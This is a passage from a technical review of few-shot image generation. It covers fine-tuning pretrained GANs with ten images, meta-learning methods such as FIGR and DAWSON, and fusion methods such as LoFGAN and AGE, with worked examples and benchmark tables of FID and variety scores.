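Here D is the discriminator's raw score. The discriminator raises the quantity above by scoring the real image higher than its generated partner, and the generator lowers it by closing or reversing the gap. Because every real image is used as a comparison, the generator can't ignore whole groups of real images as easily.

The relative loss is unstable on its own, so R3GAN adds the R1 penalty, which StyleGAN2 also uses, and a matching penalty (R2) on steep changes in the score around generated images. Huang and colleagues tested the ordinary and relative losses on a set of images made from handwritten digits, with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. With only the R1 penalty, training broke down under both losses. With both penalties, the generator produced 693 of the kinds under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under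 the relative loss.

They then removed ten features from StyleGAN2, including the network that preprocesses the random vector, the noise added at each stage, and a layer that gives the discriminator a measure of how varied each batch is. In short training runs on the 70,000 FFHQ faces, this raised FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and replacing the old layers with modern ones lowered it to 7.05. After full training the FID was 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of the recovery came from the newer layers, which the stable loss made usable.

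In October 2025, Pan and colleagues adapted R3GAN to their set of about 3,600 embryo images. None of the work above had tested training with few images. R3GAN normally starts with strong penalties and weakens them early in training. Pan and colleagues reasoned that a small dataset needs the opposite, because the discriminator memorises more as training goes on. The table lists the main steps.

| Setting | Best FID |
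|---|---|
| Penalty strength falls from 150 to 15 in the first fifth of training | about 259 |
| No change in settings during training | 106 |
| Penalty falls slowly throughout training | 70 |
| Penalty rises from 15 to 150 | 60 |
| Penalty rises from 7 to 75, with more augmentation late in training | 57 |
| Penalty rises from 5 to 40, with longer training | 36 |

ADA also starts gently and tightens later. Pan and colleagues changed several settings at once in the last steps and repeated only one of their comparisons with different random seeds, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each change.

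Pan and colleagues generated images to help a classifier recognise the three-cell stage of an embryo, which is so brief that few pictures of it exist. After they added these images to balance the training set, the classifier found 69 per cent of three-cell embryos, up from 6 per cent, and did no worse on the other stages. Its F1 score, which combines this share with the share of its three-cell labels that are correct, rose from 0.11 to 0.60. These figures imply that only about half of the embryos it labelled "three-cell" were at that stage.

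## Adapting a trained face generator with ten images

Projected GAN and Vision-aided GAN use pretraining only for the discriminator, while fine-tuning uses it for the generator too. In fine-tuning, a GAN already trained on one collection of images (the source) continues ordinary GAN training on another (the target). The source images count as background data, and the target images are the new-class examples.

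### Fine-tuning with thousands of images

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018) published *Transferring GANs*, the first study of fine-tuning GANs that they knew of. They trained a GAN on ImageNet, continued training it on photographs of bedrooms, and compared it with GANs that started from random weights.

| Bedroom photographs | FID, random weights | FID, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 256.1 | 93.4 |
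| 10,000 | 73.7 | 47.0 |
| 50,000 | 45.5 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 32.9 | 24.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.0 | 18.5 |

The fine-tuned GAN did about as well with 10,000 photographs as the one trained from scratch did with 50,000. Wang and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning reduces the number of images needed by a factor of two to five.

They also tried reusing only one of the two networks, with 100,000 bedroom images. Reusing only the discriminator improved FID slightly, from 32.87 when training from scratch to 30.57. Reusing only the generator made it much worse, at 56.16, probably because an untrained discriminator gives poor feedback that damages the generator's weights before the discriminator has learned anything useful.

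### What goes wrong with ten images

Plain fine-tuning on only ten target images produces a generator that makes near-copies of those ten. In *Few-shot Image Generation via Cross-domain Correspondence*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2021) explain that the discriminator can memorise such a small set and then force the generator to reproduce it.

The generator also loses its ability to make thousands of different faces, because that ability is stored entirely in its weights and nothing in the objective preserves them. *Few-shot Image Generation with Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked the weights during fine-tuning and found that they moved far from their starting values within a few hundred steps. Two random vectors that used to give very different faces may then give the same painting.

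Ojha and colleagues found that adaptive augmentation had little or no effect when they adapted a face generator to ten sketches. With ten caricatures, it made the generated images worse because the rotations it applied appeared in them.

### Freezing layers and protecting weights

One remedy is Freeze-D, which keeps the discriminator layers closest to the pixels fixed and trains only the later ones (Mo, Cho and Shin, 2020, *Freeze the Discriminator*). It relies on the assumption that the early layers detect generic features, which the later layers use to decide whether an image is real. *On Leveraging Pretrained GANs for Generation with Limited Data* (Zhao, Cong and Carin, 2020) supports this assumption with the finding that the filters closest to the pixels, in both the generator and the discriminator, are still useful when the target images look quite different from the source images.

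Mo and colleagues fine-tuned a face generator on animal faces, with about 100 pictures of each animal. On dogs, Freeze-D lowered the best FID from 64.28 with plain fine-tuning to 61.46. It also made training more stable. Plain fine-tuning worsened to 67.42 by the end of training, while Freeze-D finished at 61.67.

Li and colleagues protect the generator instead, with a method that other researchers had developed to stop classifiers from forgetting old classes when they learn new ones. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing weights, and the penalty is larger for the weights that matter most:

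1. The source generator makes a set of images.
2. For each weight, the program estimates how sharply the discriminator's judgement of those images responds to a change in that weight. This quantity is the Fisher information, F.
3. The program fine-tunes the GAN on the target images with the penalty added to the usual loss.

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{S,i})^2$$

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ_S,ᵢ is its value in the source generator, and λ sets the overall strength. If two weights each move by 0.1, and F is 10 for one and 0.01 for the other, their penalties before multiplication by λ are 0.1 and 0.0001. The penalty for changing the important weight is therefore a thousand times as large.

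Li and colleagues based this penalty on an experiment in which they trained a small GAN on about 200,000 photographs of faces and fine-tuned it on about 80,000 cartoon faces (emoji). The weights in the generator's last layer changed least and had by far the highest Fisher information. The penalty therefore discourages changes to the weights that change little when a GAN is fine-tuned on enough images.

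If the strength λ is too low, the generator copies the examples, and if it is too high, the images keep too many details of the source. When Li and colleagues raised λ 10,000-fold, the variety of the images rose steadily, but FID was worse at the highest setting (80.21) than at the one they chose (74.87).

With that setting and ten emoji, their method did better than MineGAN (FID 86.44), an earlier method that trains a small extra network to choose the generator's random inputs. Their method's FID was 84.36 with one emoji and 55.74 with 10,000. Most of what the generator needed was evidently already in the source, since 10,000 times as many examples lowered FID by only a third.

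In a test with artistic portraits, people tried to pick the generated image from a pair and were wrong 48 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A near-copy of a real portrait would also fool people, so this result is evidence of realism but not of variety.

### Keeping the differences between images

Ojha and colleagues constrain the generated images rather than the weights. The source generator already makes faces that differ from one another in sensible ways, and the adapted generator should preserve those differences. Any two random vectors should produce sketches that are about as similar to each other as the faces they produced before adaptation.

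To enforce this, the program keeps an unchanged copy of the source generator. It feeds the same batch of four random vectors to the copy and to the generator it is adapting. At several layers, it measures how similar each image's features are to those of the other three, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A softmax then turns the three similarities s into shares that add up to 1:

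$$p_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}$$

The loss compares the shares q from the adapted generator with the shares p from the source, and adds the results over all the images and layers:

$$L_{\text{dist}}=\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{\text{images}}\;\sum_{j} q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

Take four made-up faces, A, B, C and D. In the source, A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and so do C and D. A and C have a similarity of 0.4, as do B and D, and the remaining two pairs have a similarity of 0. Each face then has one close match, one moderate match and one unrelated face, so the calculation is the same for all four:

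| Generator | Similarities to the other three | Shares | Loss per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.8, 0.4, 0.0 | 47%, 32%, 21% | – |
| Adapted, differences kept | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 47%, 32%, 21% | 0 |
| Adapted, all images alike | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.053 |

In the second row, all the sketches have become a little more alike, which is reasonable because they now share a style. The softmax is unchanged by a shift that affects all three similarities equally, so the loss is zero. In the last row, the generator makes the same picture every time. Each image adds 0.053 to the loss, for a batch total of 0.21 per layer. Ojha and colleagues multiply the loss by between 1,000 and 10,000, so collapse carries a large penalty.

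A generator that copied the ten examples would be slightly better than this, because it could make ten different pictures. But if it made each equally often, about half of all batches of four would contain a repeated picture. Even when all four pictures were different, the similarities between them would be unlikely to match those between the source faces.

Ojha and colleagues also relax the requirements on generated images. They pick ten fixed points among the possible random vectors, as many as there are training images. One discriminator judges whole images, but only those made from vectors very close to these points. For all other images, a second discriminator judges small patches, between 22 and 61 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image. These images have to reproduce the texture of a sketch but need not resemble any of the ten sketches as a whole. When the researchers used only the patch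 discriminator, the images were more varied but less well formed, because it never judged a complete face.

### Scores with ten images

FID works here only if a larger collection of target images exists for comparison. Ojha and colleagues trained on ten images from each collection and compared the generated images with the full collections, which contained about 2,500 photographs of babies, 2,700 of people in sunglasses, and 300 sketches.

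To measure variety, they matched each of 1,000 generated images to the training image it most resembled, then averaged the distances between images matched to the same training image. The distance, LPIPS, approximates how different two pictures look to people. A generator that exactly copied the ten images would score 0.

| Method | FID, babies | FID, sunglasses | FID, sketches | Variety, caricatures | Variety, paintings | Variety, sketches |
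|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 104.79 | 55.61 | 53.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| With adaptive augmentation | 102.58 | 53.64 | 66.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Freeze-D | 110.92 | 51.29 | 46.54 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 87.41 | 59.73 | 71.25 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Correspondence loss | 74.39 | 42.13 | 45.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The correspondence loss had the best score in every column, though its lead in variety on sketches is small. Freeze-D's images were no more varied than those from plain fine-tuning, so its benefit with 100 images does not seem to carry over to ten. Faults can also raise the variety score, because distorted images differ from one another. Adaptive augmentation, for example, scored 0.50 on caricatures even though some came out rotated.

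Another measure, coverage, is the share of real photographs that have a generated image close by. For photographs of babies, it was 25 per cent with plain fine-tuning, 33 per cent with elastic weight consolidation and 47 per cent with the correspondence loss.

### Choosing the source

Karras and colleagues found that the variety of the source images mattered more than their resemblance to the target. A GAN learned the faces of FFHQ equally well whether it started from CelebA-HQ, a less varied collection of celebrity faces, or from LSUN Dog, a more varied collection of dog photographs. It could learn the cats of LSUN Cat from LSUN Dog, which is about as varied, but not from the less varied sources.

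Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, that many images of one subject help more than a wide range of subjects. Their GAN learned to generate kitchens better after pretraining on 3 million bedroom images (FID 28.54) than after pretraining on Places (34.59), a collection of 205 kinds of scene that includes several thousand kitchens.

The quality of the source generators may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' GAN had learned its source images well for bedrooms (FID 17.30) but badly for Places (55.66), and they acknowledged that better GANs might transfer better. LSUN Dog is varied but has a single subject, so it is easier for a GAN to learn than the 205 kinds of scene in Places. A reasonable rule is to start from the most varied collection that the GAN has learned well.

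The next table gives the KIDs, multiplied by 1,000, that Karras and colleagues reported for the artworks of MetFaces and for three sets of animal photographs. All the fine-tuned GANs were first trained on FFHQ.

| Target | Images | No augmentation, random weights | No augmentation, fine-tuned | ADA, random weights | ADA, fine-tuned | ADA, fine-tuned with Freeze-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetFaces | 1,336 | 35.66 | 3.16 | 2.41 | 0.81 | 1.33 |
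| Cats | about 5,000 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Dogs | about 5,000 | 9.62 | 4.63 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.12 |
| Wild animals | about 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

On MetFaces, fine-tuning alone did slightly worse than ADA alone, and combining them did about three times better than either. With ADA, starting from human faces lowered the KID for wild animals by the same factor as for painted faces, although a painted face looks much more like a photograph of a person than a leopard does. But for dogs, fine-tuning made the result slightly worse.

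These results come from more than a thousand target images, enough for the GAN to learn what a cat looks like. With ten, nearly all of that knowledge has to come from the source, so the similarity between source and target matters much more. Li and colleagues adapted a face generator to ten images from each of four targets. FID was 67.08 for women's faces, 76.25 for emoji, 107.67 for cats and 164.83 for pencil landscapes. The generated landscapes still showed the outline of a face.

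### A new style or a new class

A generator trained on FFHQ already produces faces with varied poses, hair and expressions, so ten sketches, caricatures or pictures of babies only have to supply a style or an age. Ojha and colleagues' generated sketches included hats although none of the ten training sketches had one, because the generator had learned hats from FFHQ's 70,000 photographs. The ten examples determine whatever the original training doesn't, sometimes wrongly. When Ojha and colleagues adapted a car generator to ten wrecked cars, a red car turned orange, probably because the ten included an orange car and no red one.

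Adapting a face generator to cats is a harder test, because its training images included no cats. Zhao, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Image Generation via Adaptation-Aware Kernel Modulation*, tested the existing methods on cats, dogs and wild animals, and found that elastic weight consolidation and the correspondence loss did worse than plain fine-tuning. Both methods preserve what was important for generating human faces, whether or not it is useful for the target, so the generated cats had caps, glasses and human hairstyles.

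Their own method, AdAM, first finds out which parts of the network are useful for the target:

1. It freezes all the source GAN's filters and attaches a small set of adjustable multipliers to them, about 0.1 million numbers compared with the GAN's 30 million weights.
2. It trains only the multipliers on the ten images for 500 steps, then measures the Fisher information of each filter's multipliers.
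3. It marks the top quarter of the filters as important for the target. In the main training run these filters stay frozen, and only their multipliers change. The program fine-tunes the rest as usual.

The network uses W × (1 + M) in place of each frozen filter W, multiplying number by number, where M holds the multipliers. When M is zero, the source filter is unchanged. The trial run takes about 8 minutes, and the main run on cats takes 110 minutes.

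*A Turn Toward Better Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) loosens the link to the source in another way. Like the correspondence loss, its method compares the features of images that the source and adapted generators make from the same random vectors, but it first rotates the adapted generator's features by a matrix learned during training. A rotation turns all the features together and keeps the distances and angles between them, so the method can preserve the pattern of differences among the faces without forcing a cat's features to line up directly with a person's. The rotation lowered its FID on babies from 46.33 to 37.16.

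The table combines results from both studies for generators trained on human faces and adapted with ten images. It includes RICK, a 2023 method that, like AdAM, uses Fisher information to find the important filters.

| Method | FID, babies | FID, cats | FID, dogs | FID, wild animals | Variety, cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 101.58 | 64.68 | 151.46 | 81.30 | 0.490 |
| Freeze-D | 96.25 | 63.60 | 157.98 | 77.18 | 0.492 |
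| Elastic weight consolidation | 79.93 | 74.61 | 158.78 | 92.83 | 0.587 |
| Correspondence loss | 69.13 | 176.21 | 170.95 | 135.13 | 0.629 |
| AdAM | 48.83 | 58.07 | 100.91 | 36.87 | 0.557 |
| RICK | 39.39 | 53.27 | 98.71 | 33.02 | 0.569 |
| Feature rotation | 37.16 | 53.91 | 97.22 | 34.31 | 0.612 |

The correspondence loss produced the most varied cats but by far the worst FID, because much of the variety came from human features. Plain fine-tuning had a fairly good FID on cats, although it mostly copied the ten examples. AdAM improved on that FID by only about 10 per cent on cats, but by more than half on wild animals. An extended version of the study, *AdAM* (2023), gives standard deviations of 0.13 for AdAM's FID on cats and 1.01 on dogs, so its advantage over plain fine-tuning is not noise. Feature rotation and RICK are nearly tied on all three animal targets, and feature rotation produces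 more varied cats.

Results have therefore improved a lot since 2021, but they are still far worse than those from a full collection. Karras and colleagues' GAN, trained from random weights on about 5,000 cat images with ADA, had an FID of 3.55. That score is for larger images, so it isn't exactly comparable, but the gap between 3.55 and 53 is too wide for image size to explain.

None of these studies measured whether people or a classifier could recognise the pictures as cats. Cats are also a fairly easy new class for a face generator, because the animal photographs are close-ups of faces with two eyes above a nose, like the portraits in FFHQ. The pencil landscapes have nothing in common with a face, so they are better evidence of how the method handles a really new class, and it failed on them. Adapting a face generator with ten images therefore works well for new kinds of face and moderately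 well for animal faces.

### Adapting from a description alone

A generator can also move to a new subject without any target images. Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, use CLIP, which matches pictures with captions by turning both into lists of numbers that can be compared. To turn dogs into cats, the program calculates the difference ΔT between CLIP's numbers for "Cat" and for "Dog". It also makes an image from the same random vector with an unchanged copy of the generator and with the one it is adapting, and calculates the difference ΔI between CLIP's numbers for these two images. The loss is

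$$1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{|\Delta I|\,|\Delta T|}$$

The directional loss is zero when the image has changed in exactly the direction in which the words differ, ΔT. If the generator were rewarded only for matching the word "Cat", it could make the same ideal cat every time. The directional loss prevents this because moving from many different dogs to a single cat takes many different directions, which can't all match ΔT.

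Gal and colleagues compared their dog-to-cat generator with methods trained on 5, 10 or 100 cat photographs. In 1,200 comparisons by 218 people, it beat most of the 5- and 10-image methods on quality. Its cats were also more varied than those from methods trained on 100 photographs. Some of its outputs were still dogs, or something between a dog and a cat, so for large changes of shape the researchers added another small network that steers the random inputs towards cats. They write that the method works best for changes of style and fine detail, and needs to start from a generator of fairly similar images.

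This method adapts the generator to cats, which it was not trained on, without using any cat images. However, the 400 million captioned pictures used to train CLIP count as background data, and the method is limited to concepts those pictures cover, such as cats.

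## Learning from thousands of other classes first: the FIGR experiment and other meta-learning

A generator trained only on faces adapts well to sketches of faces but badly to pencil landscapes. Clouâtre and Demers, who had claimed that GANs need orders of magnitude more images than people, trained their GAN on thousands of small classes instead of thoroughly on one large class. Each time, it trains briefly on a few images of one class, as it will later have to do with a new class. Researchers call this approach meta-learning.

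### Reptile

Clouâtre and Demers built their method, FIGR (few-shot image generation with Reptile), on an existing algorithm. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced Reptile and tested it on classifiers. It looks for good starting weights, φ, from which a network can learn any related task in a few steps:

1. The program picks a task at random.
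2. It copies φ and trains the copy on that task for k ordinary gradient steps, which gives the weights φ̃.
3. It moves φ a small fraction ε of the way towards φ̃, discards the copy and starts again.

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\epsilon\,(\tilde\phi-\phi)$$

With k = 1, this amounts to training one network on all the tasks at once. Nichol and colleagues used sine waves to show that taking more steps makes a difference. Each task was a wave of random height and position. The network saw 10 points on the wave and had to predict the whole curve. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained on all of them at once learns to output a flat line. Reptile's starting weights also give a nearly flat line, but after 32 gradient steps on the 10 points, the network reproduces the right wave, even where it saw no points.

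To explain this, Nichol and colleagues calculated the gradient that Reptile in effect follows downhill. For a small step size α, its average is approximately

$$k\,A-\tfrac{1}{2}k(k-1)\,\alpha\,B$$

A is the gradient of the average loss over all tasks, so following it alone would be ordinary joint training. B is the direction in which gradients from different batches of the same task become more alike, and the minus sign means Reptile moves in that direction. When those gradients agree, a training step on some examples of a class also improves the network on the others. When k = 1, the second term is zero.

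This explanation fits FIGR only loosely, because Clouâtre and Demers used the same four or eight images in every step of a practice round. Their batches differed only in the random vectors given to the generator, and agreement between such batches doesn't guarantee that the generator will do well on other images of the class.

### One step of FIGR

Each class of images is a task, and the program keeps starting weights for both the discriminator (Φ_d) and the generator (Φ_g). It copies both to W_d and W_g and draws n images x of a random class. The inner loop then repeats these two updates 10 times:

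$$W_d\leftarrow W_d-\alpha\nabla L_D(W_d,W_g,x)$$

$$W_g\leftarrow W_g-\alpha\nabla L_G(W_d,W_g)$$

L_D and L_G are the two networks' losses, and α is 0.0001. The discriminator tries to give real images a higher average score than generated ones, with a penalty that controls how steeply the score can change. The generator tries to raise the scores of its own images. After the tenth round, the outer loop moves both sets of starting weights towards the trained copies:

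$$\Phi_d\leftarrow\Phi_d+\beta\,(W_d-\Phi_d)\qquad\Phi_g\leftarrow\Phi_g+\beta\,(W_g-\Phi_g)$$

A toy GAN with one weight in each network shows the arithmetic. Suppose an image is a single brightness value. The generator always outputs the brightness g, and the discriminator scores an image as d times its brightness. The few images in the practice class have an average brightness of 4. Ignoring the penalty, the discriminator's loss is d(g − 4) and the generator's is −dg, so each inner step adds α(4 − g) to d, then α times the new d to g. The table uses α = 0.5, two inner steps and β = 0.1.

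| | d | g |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights Φ | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| After inner step 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| After inner step 2 (W) | 2.50 | 4.25 |
| W − Φ | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| New starting weights | 1.15 | 2.225 |

The copy has learned to make images of about the right brightness, and the starting weights have moved a tenth of the way towards the copy's weights. If the next practice class has a brightness of 1, training on it will move d back down to about 1.01 and leave g almost unchanged at 2.24. Over thousands of classes, the starting weights should settle not far from a good solution for any of them. Nichol and colleagues give the same explanation for Reptile in general, but call it informal and rely much more on their gradient calculation.

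Clouâtre and Demers also argue that if one weight reaches its best value in two inner steps and another doesn't get there in ten, the second will probably end up further from its starting value, so the outer loop will move it more. Training would then concentrate on the weights that can't be learned quickly from a new class. But in their experiments they passed the difference Φ − W to Adam instead of using the plain outer update above. Adam is a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients, which would weaken the effect.

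### The missing test loss

The best-known meta-learning algorithm when Clouâtre and Demers wrote was MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), from 2017. It also looks for good starting weights, but after the inner loop it measures the trained copy's loss on held-out examples of the same task and changes the starting weights to lower that loss.

Clouâtre and Demers gave two reasons why MAML doesn't suit GANs. First, MAML assumes that a lower loss means a better model, which doesn't hold for GANs because each network's loss depends on the other network. In the toy example, the discriminator's loss rose from −2 to 0.625 during the inner loop, even though the generated brightness went from 2 to 4.25, much closer to the target of 4. Second, MAML needs a score on test examples, and they saw no clear way to get one for a GAN. Reptile avoids both problems because it uses only the values of the trained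 weights.

### Digits, characters and icons

On each of three datasets, Clouâtre and Demers gave the GAN a few images of a class it had never seen and trained it on them for 10 gradient steps. They assembled one of the datasets, FIGR-8, for this purpose. It contains 1,548,944 black-and-white icons by designers and artists, in 18,409 classes of between eight and a few thousand icons each.

| Dataset | Background data | New images | Outer steps | The researchers' own judgement |
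|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32 pixels wide | about 54,000 digits from 0 to 8 | four 9s | 50,000 | good |
| Omniglot, 32 pixels | 32,060 drawings of 1,603 characters | 4 | 140,000 to 230,000 | good for simple characters, but people could easily spot most of the complex ones |
| Omniglot, 64 pixels | the same | 8 | 150,000 | about half might fool a person |
| FIGR-8, 32 pixels | about 1.5 million icons in 18,359 classes | 8 | 80,000 to 100,000 | arguably none would fool a person |

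The icons did have recognisable features, such as a birdlike outline or the shape of an ice cream cone. But no outside judge saw the images, so "about half" is the impression of two people who knew which ones were generated. These two people also did not measure how closely the generated images resembled the four or eight given images.

The Omniglot test was easier than the original one because Clouâtre and Demers held out 20 characters at random, so the GAN had trained on other characters from the same alphabets. The second Omniglot run improved on the first, but it used larger images and gave the GAN eight of them instead of four, so either change could have caused the improvement.

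About 1.5 million icons were available to train the GAN before it was given eight new ones, but it cannot have seen them all. Each outer step uses eight icons from one class, so 100,000 steps show it at most 800,000, about half of the collection. That is still up to 100,000 earlier icons for each new one. One possible reason for the poor results is that each class of icons came up only about five times in training, whereas each Omniglot character came up nearly 90 times in 140,000 steps. Clouâtre and Demers regarded their runs as converged, though, so longer training might not have helped.

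The initial training takes a long time. A run of 250,000 outer steps on Omniglot took 125 hours on one graphics card, although learning a new character afterwards takes only 10 steps.

### DAWSON

A year later, Liang, Liu and Liu (2020), in *DAWSON*, found a substitute for the missing test loss. Their method, which began as a student project at Stanford, uses a second discriminator as the examiner:

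1. The program splits the images of a class into a training set and a development set.
2. It trains a copy of the discriminator on the training set. The gradient of this copy's loss on the development set updates the discriminator's starting weights.
3. It trains another copy of the discriminator on the development set.
4. It trains a copy of the generator against the first discriminator, then has the second one score the generated images. The gradient of that score updates the generator's starting weights.

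The second discriminator trained on images that the generator's own discriminator did not, so it should give a low score to a generator that has learned only quirks of the training set.

Liang and colleagues tested DAWSON on the same digit task as FIGR, with four images of a 9. They cut the meta-training time from 577 minutes to 33 by also training the discriminator to identify the digit, which raised the diversity score from 7.32 to 8.61 (real digits scored 9.98). They also applied DAWSON to a music generator and adapted it to new genres with tens of songs, but did not measure the results.

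DAWSON reports that Reptile was easier to train in GANs than MAML, which supports Clouâtre and Demers' choice. On photographs, DAWSON did not do noticeably better than FIGR. Its FID on flowers was 188.96 and FIGR's was 190.12, both very poor. Such methods have to train a generator's weights on three images, and ordinary fine-tuning also fails with so few.

### Learning how members of a class differ

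A second group of methods does not update the generator's weights for a new class. The generator takes an image of the class as input and has learned from other classes what it may change in that image.

*Data Augmentation Generative Adversarial Networks* (Antoniou, Storkey and Edwards, 2017) introduced the earliest GAN of this kind, the data-augmentation GAN, to produce extra training images for classifiers. Its generator compresses the given image into a short code, adds a random vector and builds a new image from the two. To stop the generator from simply returning the image it was given, the discriminator always judges a pair of images. A real pair contains two different images from the same class, while a generated pair contains the given image and the generator's output. A copy would be easy to detect because real pairs hardly ever contain the same picture twice. The discriminator receives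 no class labels, so the generator has to learn kinds of variation that are valid for every class.

Antoniou and colleagues trained their GAN on 24,000 drawings of 1,200 Omniglot characters, and separately on about 180,000 photographs of 1,802 people. Boutin and colleagues later found its drawings easy to recognise but too uniform.

Ding, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation*, made the permitted changes explicit. Their method, AGE, starts with a StyleGAN2 trained on many classes:

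1. An encoder finds the internal code w from which StyleGAN2 would produce a given training image.
2. The program averages the codes for each class. The average represents what the members of that class have in common.
3. It subtracts the average from the code of each image. What remains is the way in which this member differs from the others, such as its pose.
4. It learns a dictionary A of 100 directions, such that a combination of a few of them can reproduce any of these differences. A penalty discourages directions that overlap with the class averages, because moving along those would change the class.

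For a new class, AGE encodes a single image and adds a random combination of the directions:

$$x_{\text{new}}=G(w+\alpha A n)$$

Here G is the generator, n is a list of random strengths, one for each direction, and α sets how far to move overall. One direction opens an animal's mouth and another turns its head to the right, whatever the species.

### Fusing the given images

Fusion methods combine at least two images of the new class. *F2GAN* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2020) mixes the features of three images with weights such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then fills in details from the originals. Mixing whole images produces a ghostly overlay when they don't line up, for example when one dog's eye is where another dog's ear is.

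In 2021, Gu, Li and colleagues, in *LoFGAN*, solved this by matching parts before mixing them. An encoder turns each of three images into an 8 × 8 grid, with a list of features at each of the 64 positions. The program chooses one image as the base and picks half of its positions at random. For each of these, it finds the most similar position in each of the other two images, so that a petal goes with a petal and an eye with an eye. It then replaces the base's features φ with a mixture:

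$$\phi_{\text{new}}=\alpha_1\,\phi_{\text{base}}+\alpha_2\,\phi_{\text{match 1}}+\alpha_3\,\phi_{\text{match 2}}$$

The three weights are random, never negative, and add up to 1. A decoder turns the finished grid into an image.

The output differs more from the base image as more positions are replaced. With 10 per cent replaced, the two are almost the same. With 100 per cent replaced, a red flower with a black centre took on features of the other inputs and became a yellow flower with a green centre. FID was best at 50 per cent.

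Later fusion methods refine this scheme. WaveGAN (2022) carries fine detail past the fusion step. F2DGAN, described in Zhou's *Exact Fusion via Feature Distribution Matching for Few-shot Image Generation* (2024), matches the overall statistics of the features. *Where Is My Spot* by Zheng (2023) returns to StyleGAN and searches its input space for the region that can produce the new class.

### Scores on flowers, animals and people

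Researchers compare these methods on three collections of photographs, in which a class is a kind of flower, a kind of animal or a single person. In Gu and colleagues' split, the methods first learn from 3,400 photographs of 85 kinds of flower, 11,900 of 119 kinds of animal and about 180,000 of 1,802 people. They then generate 128 images for each held-out class.

*HypDAE* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024, updated September 2025) contains the most recent comparison. Its method uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN. It turns one image into a code with CLIP, shifts the code slightly, and generates a new image from the result with Stable Diffusion. The table also includes results from Ding and colleagues' comparison for FIGR, LoFGAN, AGE and the data-augmentation GAN. Variety is the average LPIPS distance between generated images, and higher means more varied.

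| Method | Images given | FID, flowers | FID, animals | FID, people | Variety, flowers | Variety, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIGR | 3 | 190.12 | 211.54 | 139.83 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| DAWSON | 3 | 188.96 | 208.68 | 137.82 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Data-augmentation GAN | 1 | 179.59 | 185.54 | 134.28 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| LoFGAN | 3 | 79.33 | 112.81 | 20.31 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| AGE | 1 | 45.96 | 28.04 | 34.86 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
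| WaveGAN | 3 | 42.17 | 30.35 | 4.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| F2DGAN | 3 | 38.26 | 25.24 | 4.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Zheng's method | 1 | 35.87 | 27.20 | 4.15 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| HypDAE | 1 | 24.43 | 13.14 | 5.96 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The first three methods produced nearly identical images for each class. Their scores come from their competitors, so the methods might have done better with newer networks. When Gu and colleagues rebuilt an older fusion method, MatchingGAN, with their own network design, its FID on people fell from 118.62 to 27.93, though it barely changed on flowers and animals.

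The column for people is the least reliable because researchers test on different numbers of people. When Ding and colleagues tested a single trained model, its FID was 78.83 on 2 people, 41.07 on 50 and 34.86 on 572. The flower scores come from only about 2,200 generated images, so they are also inflated, but by similar amounts for every method.

HypDAE beats the GANs by a wide margin on flowers and animals, but it builds on Stable Diffusion and CLIP, whose captioned training pictures almost certainly included the held-out kinds of flower and animal. So those classes were new to the GANs but probably not to HypDAE.

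### New members of the class, or blends of the inputs

LoFGAN generates images by blending features of the images it is given. The mixing weights add up to 1, so the feature at each replaced position lies between features that those images already had. Gu and colleagues concede that the results never differ much from the base image, and *EqGAN* (2023) adds that their details are still blurred. A blend can still be a new member of the class, though, such as a picture that combines a person's open mouth from one photograph with their hair from another.

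AGE can add things none of the given images contain. It can make a picture of two flowers from a photograph of one, and it can turn a dog's head to an angle the photograph doesn't show. The new pose comes from the other animals in the background data, so the output is more than a blend of the given images.

Training a classifier on the generated images gives a rough test of whether they belong to the class and add something new. The classifier should learn almost nothing extra if the images are copies of the real ones, and it should get worse if they show the wrong class. Antoniou and colleagues trained classifiers on new classes with and without generated images.

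| Training images per class | Omniglot characters | People |
|---|---|---|
| 5 real | 69.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 real, plus generated | 82.1% | 12.6% |
| 15 real | 82.0% | 39.3% |

Generated drawings of handwritten characters helped the classifier as much as 10 more real drawings did, but generated faces helped much less than 10 more photographs. Even the generated characters were not interchangeable with real drawings, since Antoniou and colleagues found that telling the classifier which images were generated was crucial to the gain.

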